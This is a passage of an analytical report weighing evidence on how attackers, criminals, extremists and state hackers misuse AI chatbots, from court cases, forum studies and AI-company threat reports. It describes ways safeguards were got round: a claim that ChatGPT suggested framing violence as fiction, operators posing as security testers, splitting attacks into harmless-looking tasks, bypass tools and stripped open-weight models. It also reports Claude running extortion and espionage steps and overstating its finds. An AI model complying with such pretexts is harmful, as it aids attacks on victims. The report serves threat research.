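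Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. He said that if a person had given those replies, his prosecutors would charge that person with murder, but he told reporters he was unsure whether the company was criminally liable. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT had given factual answers from public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company, in response to a civil suit, argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. No jury has yet decided whether Ikner was the gunman or whether ChatGPT's answers contributed to the deaths.

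### Tumbler Ridge and what OpenAI knew

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to the Canadian government. In June 2025 an automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the first account to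 police under its revised criteria, which recognize that a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting the police.

OpenAI has admitted that much, but what happened inside the company in June 2025 is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that officials responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that those officials had any part in the decision or that public relations influenced it. His quoted denial does not address whether the investigators had recommended telling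 the police.

Less is certain about what ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI refused to give the chat history to the provincial government, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. In September, Mother Jones claimed that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. The article does not describe its sources, as The Canadian Press notes in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). According to a second article in November, which relied on unnamed sources, ChatGPT praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on how to improve it.

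Readers may soon be able to check part of this. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that the logs be released on 8 December. She excluded the exchanges about weapons and explosives, which her ruling describes as involving "tactical advice and operational guidance", so outside experts will still lack the replies that matter most for judging uplift. OpenAI had opposed the release, partly by citing the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found that the company had not shown that the law covers ChatGPT. If other courts agree, lawsuits may make many more conversations public.

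ChatGPT could plausibly have helped her with equipment or deepened her fixation on violence, but neither has been proved so far. She attacked with guns, so any advice about explosives probably did not contribute to the deaths.

The counterfactual about the warning is better documented. ChatGPT let OpenAI see her thinking, which no one could have seen if she had used a library book, so her use of AI could have made the attack less likely to succeed. It is hard to know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented it. Mother Jones reports that police had been to her home after she started a fire in 2023, and that at one point they took guns from the house and later returned them. She used different guns in the attack. One more report might have led officers to act on the earlier ones, or they might have filed it without acting.

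### What the case collections count

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, keeps a tracker of public cases involving terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". The organization's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), which mainly announces its own test of AI models, reports that the tracker had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths, as of July 2026.

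*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) uses a narrower definition, covering only plots and attacks in 2025 in which terrorists or violent extremists used AI for operational planning. Its database includes failed plots but excludes cases in which they used AI only for propaganda. Broekaert and Webber found that perpetrators used AI to learn about methods and security, picture the attack in advance and refine their tactics.

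Both rules leave room for judgement. Chail's case probably doesn't meet the "operational assistant" criterion, unless reassurance about timing counts as assistance. The FSU shooting was mass violence, so it fits the tracker, but it may not fit the 2025 database because it had no clear ideology. In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed three girls at his school after using ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare. Wells lists him with the Las Vegas and New York bombers as attackers who used AI, but doubts that at least two of the three cases were terrorism.

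Neither rule requires that AI made a difference. A death linked to AI in the tracker is a death in an attack whose perpetrator had used AI for help. Suppose that AI raised the chance of success from 50% to 55% for every attacker in a collection, and that the successful attacks killed 70 people. Of every 55 successful attacks, 50 would have succeeded without AI, so AI caused about six of the 70 deaths. The total would also be 70 if AI made no difference and caused none of the deaths, or if the attacks were impossible without it and it caused all of them.

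One large attack can also account for most of such a total. If the charges against Ikner are right, the attackers described in this section killed ten people other than themselves, eight of them at Tumbler Ridge. Leaving out that case would reduce the number of linked deaths from ten to two.

Wells concluded in September 2025 that no public case appeared to show AI providing a capability that would have been hard to get otherwise. The later disclosures from Florida and Tumbler Ridge do not clearly contradict this. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Attackers knew how to use these weapons long before chatbots existed.

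Some practitioners think this is the wrong standard. Andrea Ringrose, who assesses threats of violence in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that vulnerable people can now assemble in minutes a plan they could not have put together themselves. Both views can be right, because the information is easy to get for someone patient and organized, but many would-be attackers are neither. Public case files could support Ringrose's view if they showed people who had tried and failed to plan an attack on their own and then managed it with a chatbot, but none of the cases here fits that pattern. She and her colleagues also see confidential cases in which someone intervened before any crime, and those rarely reach a court or a tracker.

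### Who gets caught

Suppose that 1,000 people plot attacks and 10% use AI. Police catch 20% of the plotters who don't use AI and 40% of those who do, which is 180 of the 900 non-users and 40 of the 100 users. AI users then make up 40 of the 220 people caught, or 18%, although they are only 10% of plotters.

The error can run the other way. If police caught AI users half as often as others, they would catch ten users and 180 non-users, and users would make up 5% of those caught. We therefore can't work out the true share of plotters who used AI from the 18% figure for arrested plotters unless we know how detection differs. The true share would be 10% if users are twice as easy to catch as non-users, 18% if they are equally easy, and 31% if they are half as easy.

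Plotters who use AI may be easier or harder to catch than those who don't. A chatbot's provider may flag a conversation and report it, and people who ask a commercial chatbot about weapons under their own names may be careless in other ways too. But a plotter could also use AI to learn how to avoid attention, or run an open-weight model that no company monitors. Providers also don't monitor all their customers closely. An industry source told Mother Jones that business accounts are often a "total blind spot" because providers promise to examine them only in exceptional circumstances.

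Investigators may also catch a plotter without finding the chats. If they discover the AI use of only half the users they catch in the first example, they will record 20 cases out of 220, or 9%. That is close to the true 10% only because two errors happen to cancel.

The problem is smaller for completed attacks, because police nearly always identify a mass shooter and search his devices, whereas many people who consider an attack are never noticed. The best way to estimate how many attackers use AI would be to take every completed attack of one kind over a set period and record whether investigators looked for chatbot conversations and what they found. Existing collections start from cases in which somebody reported AI use and have no matching list of cases without it.

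Official statistics do not supply that list. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks and 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences in the European Union in 2025. Dividing the tracker's 30 cases by either number would be meaningless, because the tracker covers the whole world and includes violence that is not terrorism. Europol's figures would be useful if police recorded in each case whether the suspect had discussed the offence with a chatbot.

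Where an attack happens also affects whether its details become public. The attacks and foiled plots that *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* mentions include some in the United States, Canada, Israel and Finland, where courts and journalists publish a good deal about such crimes. A Boko Haram raid that drew on a chatbot's advice would probably not leave a court file.

Even a reliable figure for the share of attackers who use chatbots would need to be compared with use among people of the same age and background. If 60% of those people use chatbots, it would not be surprising if 60% of attackers did too. Wells expected AI to appear in more terrorism cases because more people use it, often in place of a search engine. The rise that Broekaert and Webber found in 2025 could reflect more dangerous attackers, wider everyday use of AI, or police having learned to look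 for it.

### Why the cases are old

Chail's conversations took place in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT existed, and the judge described them in October 2023. The FSU transcripts became public about a year after the shooting. The trial was due to start in October 2026, but Chaney (2026) reports that it will now begin in June 2027, in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. Jurors will then see answers from a model more than two years out of date. At Tumbler Ridge, the public learned of the June 2025 ban only after the attack in February 2026, and ten months after the attack the court ordered the release of the logs.

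Case files, like the Boko Haram interviews, mostly concern older models because the evidence takes time to emerge. A plotter may prepare for months after first asking a chatbot, investigators have to search the devices, and psychiatrists may have to decide whether the suspect is fit for trial. Prosecutors often withhold evidence until the trial.

The delay also distorts trends. Suppose attackers use AI in 40 cases every year, and half of these become public the same year and the rest the next year. Someone who counts at the end of 2026 will find all 40 cases from 2024 but only 20 from 2026, and may wrongly conclude that misuse has halved.

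## What do criminals and extremists say to each other about AI?

Researchers may wait years for case files, but they can often read offenders' posts on online forums within days. Offenders use the forums to sell tools, ask for help and complain. Someone who tries and fails to get working malware from a chatbot may well say so there, even though he is unlikely to appear in a court file.

### Collecting and reading the posts

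In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has copied from criminal forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept whole threads to read each reply in context. This gave them 97,895 threads begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. That number is a poor measure of interest in AI, because a search for "model" also finds threads about phones and cars.

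Two researchers then read 3,203 of the threads, labelled what people were discussing and grouped the labels into themes. They chose 300 threads at random and another 300 from across the topics that a statistical program had found. They used a language model to pick the other 2,603, which seemed to be about using AI to write code. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

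The threads the language model selected were longer and more obviously relevant than the random ones, but they were misleading. The model had selected threads that matched its instructions, and the random threads showed that other uses of AI were far more common. Journalists and security companies risk the same error when they pick out striking posts about AI hacking.

In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) hand-coded 163 threads, containing 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums. They found the threads through Flare Systems, a security company where one of them works, which gave them access to some invitation-only forums. They asked Flare's AI search tool how people discussed AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025, and chose the 163 from the 12,707 threads it returned. They left out AI pornography, automated cryptocurrency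 investment and bare lists of tools, so the study can't show how common those are. Their percentages are shares of all theme mentions, so they don't show what share of criminals did any of these things.

### Spam, romance fraud and routine code

Hughes and colleagues started with two possible futures for cybercrime. In the "stand-alone complex", named after a Japanese science fiction series, one person runs the automated equivalent of a criminal gang. In the milder "vibercrime", AI brings more beginners into cybercrime and saves skilled people some time, but the business stays much the same. The name comes from vibe coding, which means describing a program to an AI model and paying little attention to the code it writes. Hughes and colleagues found elements of both futures by the end of 2025, but no widespread disruption.

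Forum members mainly used AI in schemes that already depended on automation and earned very little per item. They filled websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, produced e-books and ran social media bots. Many of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work, because search engines and social media companies penalize obvious spam. AI also hurt some of these businesses. Members complained that people asked chatbots or read Google's AI summaries instead of visiting their sites, and responded by generating even more pages.

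Romance fraudsters had used ready-made photos and videos for years before they could generate them. One forum member who sold sexual content under a false identity described answering customers in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, appearing on a live video call with a false face. Others thought that AI companions were taking their victims and that the remaining victims had become more suspicious. One member advised a colleague who worked with a real woman to advertise that she was real and charge more. AI may therefore make each romance fraud easier to commit but reduce the number of people who fall for one.

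Sellers on the forums also advertised fake nude images of real women for a dollar each in 2023. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of such images could indicate how well safeguards work, since few people would pay for images they could get free from any chatbot. But the price could also fall because computing got cheaper or more sellers entered the market.

Most of the people who found AI useful for programming could already program. They used it to fix errors and write routine code, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Beginners had trouble because they could not tell which part of a faulty program to fix. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum member using AI to discover a new software vulnerability or to improve malware in any important way. When one member posted a tutorial on disguising malware with DeepSeek, another replied that such methods would make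 a threat analyst's job very easy.

Beginners also have good alternatives to chatbots. Tested scripts written by others circulate on the forums, some of them free, so a chatbot has to be better than those to provide any uplift. Many newcomers also join for the company and want to learn from other hackers, which a chatbot would not offer even if it taught them the same skills.

Dupont and colleagues also found more promising ideas for fraud than for malware. Forum members discussed chatbots that would help staff in scam call centres, rehearse a deception with the fraudster or negotiate with ransomware victims. The researchers rated participants' technical expertise as high in 31.9% of the conversations and low in 39.9%. They concluded that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity in the first half of 2025.

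### Chatbots sold for crime

WormGPT is the best known of the chatbots that sellers have advertised to criminals as free of safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to such products and a lot of speculation about them, but no significant evidence that the products had helped anyone. The apparent developers of one chatbot withdrew it and complained about the press coverage. They said it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak.

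Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products in 50 conversations, but only six came up more than twice. Experienced members dismissed several as scams, and some suspected that a seller could use a hidden back door to take whatever his customers stole. Legal products came up in 61 conversations, and ChatGPT in 32 of those. Some members bought access to legal products through hacked or fraudulently obtained accounts. One seller asked $80 for a Google account with a subscription that normally cost $250 a month.

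Criminals who use mainstream models have to get around their safeguards. Early jailbreaks often worked, but from late 2024 forum members complained that new ones were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues see this as evidence that safeguards help even when people can bypass them, because having to keep finding new jailbreaks makes it harder to build a business on a jailbroken model.

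This is compatible with what former Boko Haram members said about getting past refusals, because the fighters had trainers to help them and needed an answer only now and then. A spammer who sends thousands of requests a day needs a method that keeps working. Safeguards that make large-scale fraud unprofitable may therefore do little to stop a small group that needs a few answers.

Another way around safeguards is to use an open-weight model from which someone has removed them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for such models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. They mapped which of 17,104 models derived from which others and what data their makers had used. Starting from 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored, they used a program to follow these links and identify 11,598 in all. They tested 84 of these, chosen at random,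 and all were uncensored. In a test of several ways to remove safeguards, retrained models answered about 78% of harmful questions, compared with about 21% for the models they came from.

The figure of 11,598 overstates the threat from cybercrime. About three quarters of the models were compressed versions of others, made to run on cheaper hardware. Their makers mostly described them as suitable for general uncensored conversation or for sexual role-play and stories. Only 413, or 3.6%, were labelled for offensive cybersecurity, which can include legitimate security testing. The most popular, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that was released without safeguards and that people download for many reasons.

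Lin and colleagues also searched three criminal forums for the models' names and collected 16,106 listings, of which only 32 were relevant. Twenty of these promoted applications built on uncensored models, and most of the others explained how to build one at home. Uncensored models are therefore easy to get, but there is much less evidence that forum members use them for crime. Members in both other studies complained that models on their own computers were slower and less capable than commercial ones. This drawback will matter less as open-weight models improve.

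### Why some criminals dislike AI

Some forum members used chatbots to write long explanations of basic topics to build a reputation. Others found these posts insulting and said they had come to talk to people. Several forums were losing users and tried to revive interest with AI features, including their own chatbots. Members complained about these features too, and some posts suggested that one forum was banning people for criticizing its owner too much.

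AI also threatened members' status and income. Hackers admire technical skill, and some argued that relying on AI would make them lose it. From mid-2025, members worried more about losing programming jobs, including legal ones. Hughes and colleagues think that if AI causes mass layoffs, some skilled developers may turn to fraud and cybercrime, and that this could become AI's most important effect on crime. The number of attempts (*N*) would then rise even if AI gave no criminal any useful advice.

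In the conversations that Dupont and colleagues coded, concerns about AI made up 17.6% of the themes recorded. Half of these were doubts about whether AI was any good, and a little over a quarter were complaints about worse information on the forums. Other members worried about getting caught. They believed OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and advised each other to remove anything revealing from their questions. When one member asked about other people's most impressive uses of AI, someone replied that a person who can run doesn't need a crutch, but such outright rejection was rare, at 0.8%.

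Malware authors have a reason to belittle AI, because it may make the skill they sell cheaper. One admitted that he was probably trying to protect his job. People who sell AI tools have a reason to exaggerate what AI can do. The most useful posts come from members who have nothing to sell and describe what they tried and what went wrong, because admitting failure does little for their reputation.

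### What forum members discussed in 2026

*AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, describes posts up to April 2026. From January onwards, Sophos saw more advertisements by people who wanted to hire or work with specialists in using AI. Others sold access to mainstream models or offered voice bots for telephone fraud. Sophos did not check whether the advertised products worked. It found that only a limited number of threat actors had made generative AI part of their tools for deceiving people.

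Some sellers used AI mainly as a marketing label. One advertised a new version of Cobalt Strike, an established tool for attacking networks, that could connect to Claude. Sophos thought such additions mostly made existing methods more convenient. That gives criminals some help, but much less than a customer might expect from the advertisement.

Hughes and colleagues had found almost no discussion of AI agents for running cybercrime operations and no market for such services. The advertisements Sophos saw could mean that a market began to develop in early 2026. But Sophos selected its examples to show the range of what was on offer, so they don't show how common such offers were. A random sample of threads from the same forums in 2025 and 2026 would be a better test of whether anything had changed.

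Growth rates can be even harder to interpret than examples. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) cites the security company Flashpoint's finding that discussions of malicious AI use rose by 1,500% between November and December 2025. That could be a rise from 10 discussions to 160 or from 10,000 to 160,000. In the Cambridge data, no AI topic exceeded 100 threads in any month, although the program that sorted the threads left many of them without a topic.

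The models also improved after most of these posts were written, so the poor results that members reported in 2025 came from weaker ones. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not publicly release Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find software vulnerabilities and combine them about as well as highly skilled human researchers. Some forum members doubted that the model was this capable, while others speculated about what they could do with it.

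### What extremists advise each other

Extremists discuss AI on messaging apps, on private servers and in magazines for supporters. According to ADF Magazine (2026), in 2023 Islamic State published a guide to using generative AI securely, and in February 2024 a media group linked to al-Qaeda announced an AI workshop. The Independent (Uganda) reports that al-Qaeda supporters also received a guide to chatbots that year. Some Islamic State supporters objected to AI on religious grounds. According to GNET, AI first came into wide use on one of the supporters' servers in March 2024.

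Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region, Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), has given more detailed advice. *Light of Darkness* (Nunez-Guerra, 2025) analysed all seven issues of ISKP's technology bulletin, published between July 2023 and June 2025. The earlier issues were mostly about avoiding surveillance and keeping propaganda online. In the seventh, ISKP told supporters that each of them had a religious duty to learn about AI. It recommended using AI to translate, write persuasive messages and study what opponents write, but warned against relying on it too much.

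The bulletin also compared how four chatbots handled users' data. It advised against using DeepSeek for anything sensitive, because it was unclear what happened to that data. Many criminals on the forums liked DeepSeek, though, because it refused fewer requests, and some ran it on their own computers to avoid monitoring. ISKP seems to have worried more about exposing its supporters than about refusals, which makes sense if they mostly wanted translations and propaganda.

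Experts cited by Small Wars Journal (2026) see the guidance as a shift from scepticism to endorsement. The guidance is good evidence of what ISKP's media staff want supporters to do, but supporters may ignore it. Nunez-Guerra notes that AI is still a fairly rare subject in the group's media, which she attributes to distrust of outside technology and a belief that existing tools are good enough.

Extremists who urge others to use AI can also be repeating what they have read in the news. Fortune (2025) quoted a user of a pro-Islamic State site who noted that intelligence agencies feared AI would help recruitment and urged supporters to "make their nightmares into reality". Much of the talk about voice cloning and deepfakes on the criminal forums was also about news reports. Researchers who cite such posts as confirmation of the reports are counting the same evidence twice.

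Neves works for Moonshot, an organization that monitors extremists online. He describes Islamic State supporters asking each other how to use chatbots without safeguards, and Telegram channels that teach supporters about AI. He also found sovereign citizens, who believe that they are not subject to their government's laws, sharing prompts, working out how to get the answers they wanted and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Another chatbot promoted among them offered legal advice. DW's article *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* repeats this finding but calls the sovereign citizens only "extremist actors", which makes sharing subscriptions sound like preparation for violence.

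Neves thinks that extremists are well behind criminals in their use of AI, but that the gap may narrow because some people belong to both groups. He points to the Com, a loose online network that includes both hackers and groups that blackmail or threaten young people. Sellers there advertise AI tools for finding victims and publishing their private details. One tool had a professional-looking website, and an earlier version of the site named the administrator of a blackmail channel as a contact. This is good evidence that someone is trying to sell AI tools to violent extremists, but the advertisements don't show how many people bought the tools or whether they worked.

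### Silence on the forums and crimes elsewhere

Hughes and colleagues base part of their conclusion on what forum members did not post. They argue that if AI had greatly improved cybercrime, people would have sold tools and guides based on it, as they did with earlier innovations. This argument is reasonable for products that criminals need to buy from each other, but weaker when ordinary AI products are good enough. When members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use the agents that legitimate companies already offered. A lack of criminal AI tools can therefore mean either that AI is useless for a task or that criminals can already do it with ordinary products.

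A decline in discussion is ambiguous for the same reason. Talk about criminal chatbots fell after early 2024, which Hughes and colleagues connect with disappointment. Talk about generating articles also fell, but they suggest this was because people had learned how to do it and no longer needed to ask. Both explanations are plausible because the researchers had read the posts, and monthly counts alone would not have been enough to distinguish them.

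Successful criminals also have reasons to keep quiet. A method for getting around a bank's checks loses its value once the bank learns about it, and security analysts read the forums. Some analysts post there under false identities, so an unknown number of the supposed criminals in these studies may be analysts. Organized groups can discuss their work in private, and people who work for a state have even less reason to ask strangers for help. The forum studies are best read as evidence about the criminals who use forums, many of whom are beginners or run small schemes.

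Known crimes are a partial check on the forum posts. Neves describes a small group of hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records, and got past the safeguards by claiming to be security testers. They were relatively unskilled, according to the researchers he cites, though they knew something about cybersecurity. The theft became public in February 2026, two months after the Cambridge data end. It is a counterexample to the idea that AI is useful only to experts, though it doesn't show that most beginners can do the same. Like the extortion campaign Anthropic discovered in 2025, it shows that an important case of misuse can occur while most forum members are still complaining about bad code.

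Even if almost all forum members fail to get past a safeguard, one who succeeds can sell access to the rest until the company notices. A group called Storm-2139 used exposed login details to get into Microsoft's AI service and built tools to bypass its safeguards. The group then sold access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities, to customers who did not need to know how to jailbreak anything.

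Evidence about the amount of fraud is less direct. Dupont and colleagues cite early findings by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, which suggest that AI tools make online scams considerably larger and more profitable. But successful fraudsters may be better able to afford AI tools, so AI may not be the cause of the difference. Hughes and colleagues mention another study that found more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT came out than before, but many other things changed over that period.

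Hughes and colleagues recommend interviewing members of these communities. An interviewer could ask a fraudster why he stopped posting about AI, and whether he had given up on it or started making money from it.

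## What do company and government investigations show about state and criminal groups?

Spies and organized criminals seldom discuss their work on open forums, but AI companies have records of how some of them used AI. These records are most useful alongside evidence from the victims.

### How an AI company finds a group

Investigations often begin when automated classifiers flag an account's conversations as possible misuse. Analysts then search for other accounts that seem to belong to the same people. OpenAI (2025) said it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges with a model. A single exchange may reveal little, because a security tester and a thief could make much the same request to check whether some passwords still work.

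Other investigations begin with a tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that used Claude to write items for a local radio station. Anthropic first identified the operation after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

Analysts try to identify the people behind an account by comparing the language of the requests, the working hours, the internet addresses and the choice of targets with what they know about earlier campaigns. Even if they identify a person, they may not learn who that person works for. In the same publication, Anthropic traced an espionage operation to Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They collected material that matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence, but they concentrated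 their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which is odd for foreign espionage. They could have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or practising. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name an agency behind it.

The company then bans the accounts, shares what it has learned with authorities and other companies, and publishes a few cases. Anthropic says the cases it published in September 2026 are the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical misuse. For a broader sample, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them, or 67.3%, had used AI to create tools for attacks, such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That percentage covers only accounts Anthropic caught, so it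 would overstate how common malware is if Anthropic's classifiers recognize malware more easily than other cyber misuse.

### The extortion of 17 organizations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it secret. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

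The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions that listed preferred methods and falsely described the attacks as authorized security testing. Claude then searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through networks and disguised tools that security software might block. It also sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

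Several of the thefts succeeded. Anthropic mentions data taken from a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution, but does not say whether any victim paid. It does not name the criminal or a country. One published exhibit includes a request for replies in Russian. That would be weak evidence of nationality even in an original document, and Anthropic labels its exhibits "simulated", so readers cannot tell how closely they follow the real files.

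Anthropic's statements about how much Claude did on its own seem to conflict. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as OODA Loop reported. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in this case. Both statements can be true if Claude worked on every stage while a person directed it, but someone who read only the first would probably think Claude had acted much more independently.

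### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more automated campaign, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

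The operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave these tasks to several copies of Claude. The copies explored networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data by its intelligence value. The operators chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

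Anthropic estimated from the number and speed of requests that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That figure doesn't count the work of building the software that coordinated the attacks. Klein said that people did this work and that it was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Suppose Claude did 90 hours of work during the attacks and people did 10, making Claude's share 90%. If people had also spent 100 hours building the software, Claude's share of the whole project would be 45%. That share would rise as the group reused the software, so no single percentage describes how automated the campaign was.

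Klein also told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. That estimate is closer to a measure of uplift than the 80 to 90% figure, but it comes from one expert. A state agency may well have ten people to spare, so the saving would matter more to a small gang.

Claude's mistakes made it less useful to the operators, who had to check its results. It sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

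Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, as The Stack reported. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups and that its targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The group's members also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently did nothing on a Chinese holiday. This schedule is weak evidence because anyone can imitate it and many people in China who don't work for the ministry keep similar hours. The overlaps with earlier groups are much stronger evidence if they are specific enough, but Klein said he could not disclose everything the company had. China's foreign ministry said that the country does not support hacking.

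### What outside researchers wanted to see

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the internet addresses or files an attacker used. Anthropic published none with its account of the Chinese campaign. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without them, other organizations could not check whether the same group had attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told his LinkedIn followers that the publication contained nothing they could act on. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public.

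That reply helps defenders who have such an agreement more than it helps readers who want to know whether the story is accurate. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs that would verify the campaign, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to step in and how reliable the results were.

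Publishing full logs would expose the victims' data and show other attackers how to carry out similar attacks. A company could instead let a few independent experts read the logs in confidence and publish their conclusions. The experts could check the 80 to 90% estimate and count how many of the passwords Claude reported were real.

Anthropic has since become more open about indicators. Its September 2026 publication includes some for several cases, such as internet addresses that attackers used. This partly answers Beaumont's objection, but Tentler and Easterly were asking about the conversations themselves.

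Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the story a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic benefits if readers believe that its model is powerful, and it ended its account of the Chinese campaign by advising security teams to use AI for defence. It argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defenders. But disclosing that spies used Claude to break into government agencies also invites regulation and lawsuits. Anthropic's commercial motive is a better reason to doubt its emphasis and wording than to think it invented the attacks.

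Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, a closely watched American model, when they could run their own. She suggested that they wanted to get caught, to show the US government what they could do. They may instead have thought Claude was better. Selection bias also partly explains the puzzle, because Anthropic would not have known about any Chinese groups that ran such attacks on private models.

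Beaumont also argued that the techniques were ordinary and that defences against them already existed. AI companies mostly agree with him about the techniques. In October 2025 OpenAI had seen no evidence that its models gave attackers novel offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, called what he saw "new tools to do the same old job", as KERO reported. In September 2026 Anthropic still said that none of the cyber operations it described depended on an entirely new technique. It claims that AI does the labour that used to limit how many victims a group could attack. In the terms of Murray and colleagues, that is mainly volume uplift, so the lack of new techniques is not evidence against it.

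### Hotel Wi-Fi, seen from both ends

A security company normally starts with the victims' systems, where it can find malware, changed settings and stolen accounts. In the most important case of 2026, outsiders can compare that kind of evidence with evidence from an AI company.

In July, Capraro, Vaughn and three colleagues at the security company ReliaQuest reported in *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* that attackers had taken control of guest Wi-Fi equipment at hotels and conference centres to get into travellers' Microsoft accounts. The methods resembled those of APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, but the researchers did not attribute the campaign to it because they found no shared servers or code. The attackers also redirected traffic less selectively than APT28, which could mean that they were less skilled or less careful.

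On 31 July Microsoft (2026) attributed the campaign to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments say belongs to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft cited similar victims and technical similarities with the group's earlier operations. If Microsoft is right, the resemblance ReliaQuest had noticed pointed to the wrong Russian agency. Capraro and colleagues avoided that mistake by treating similar methods as insufficient evidence.

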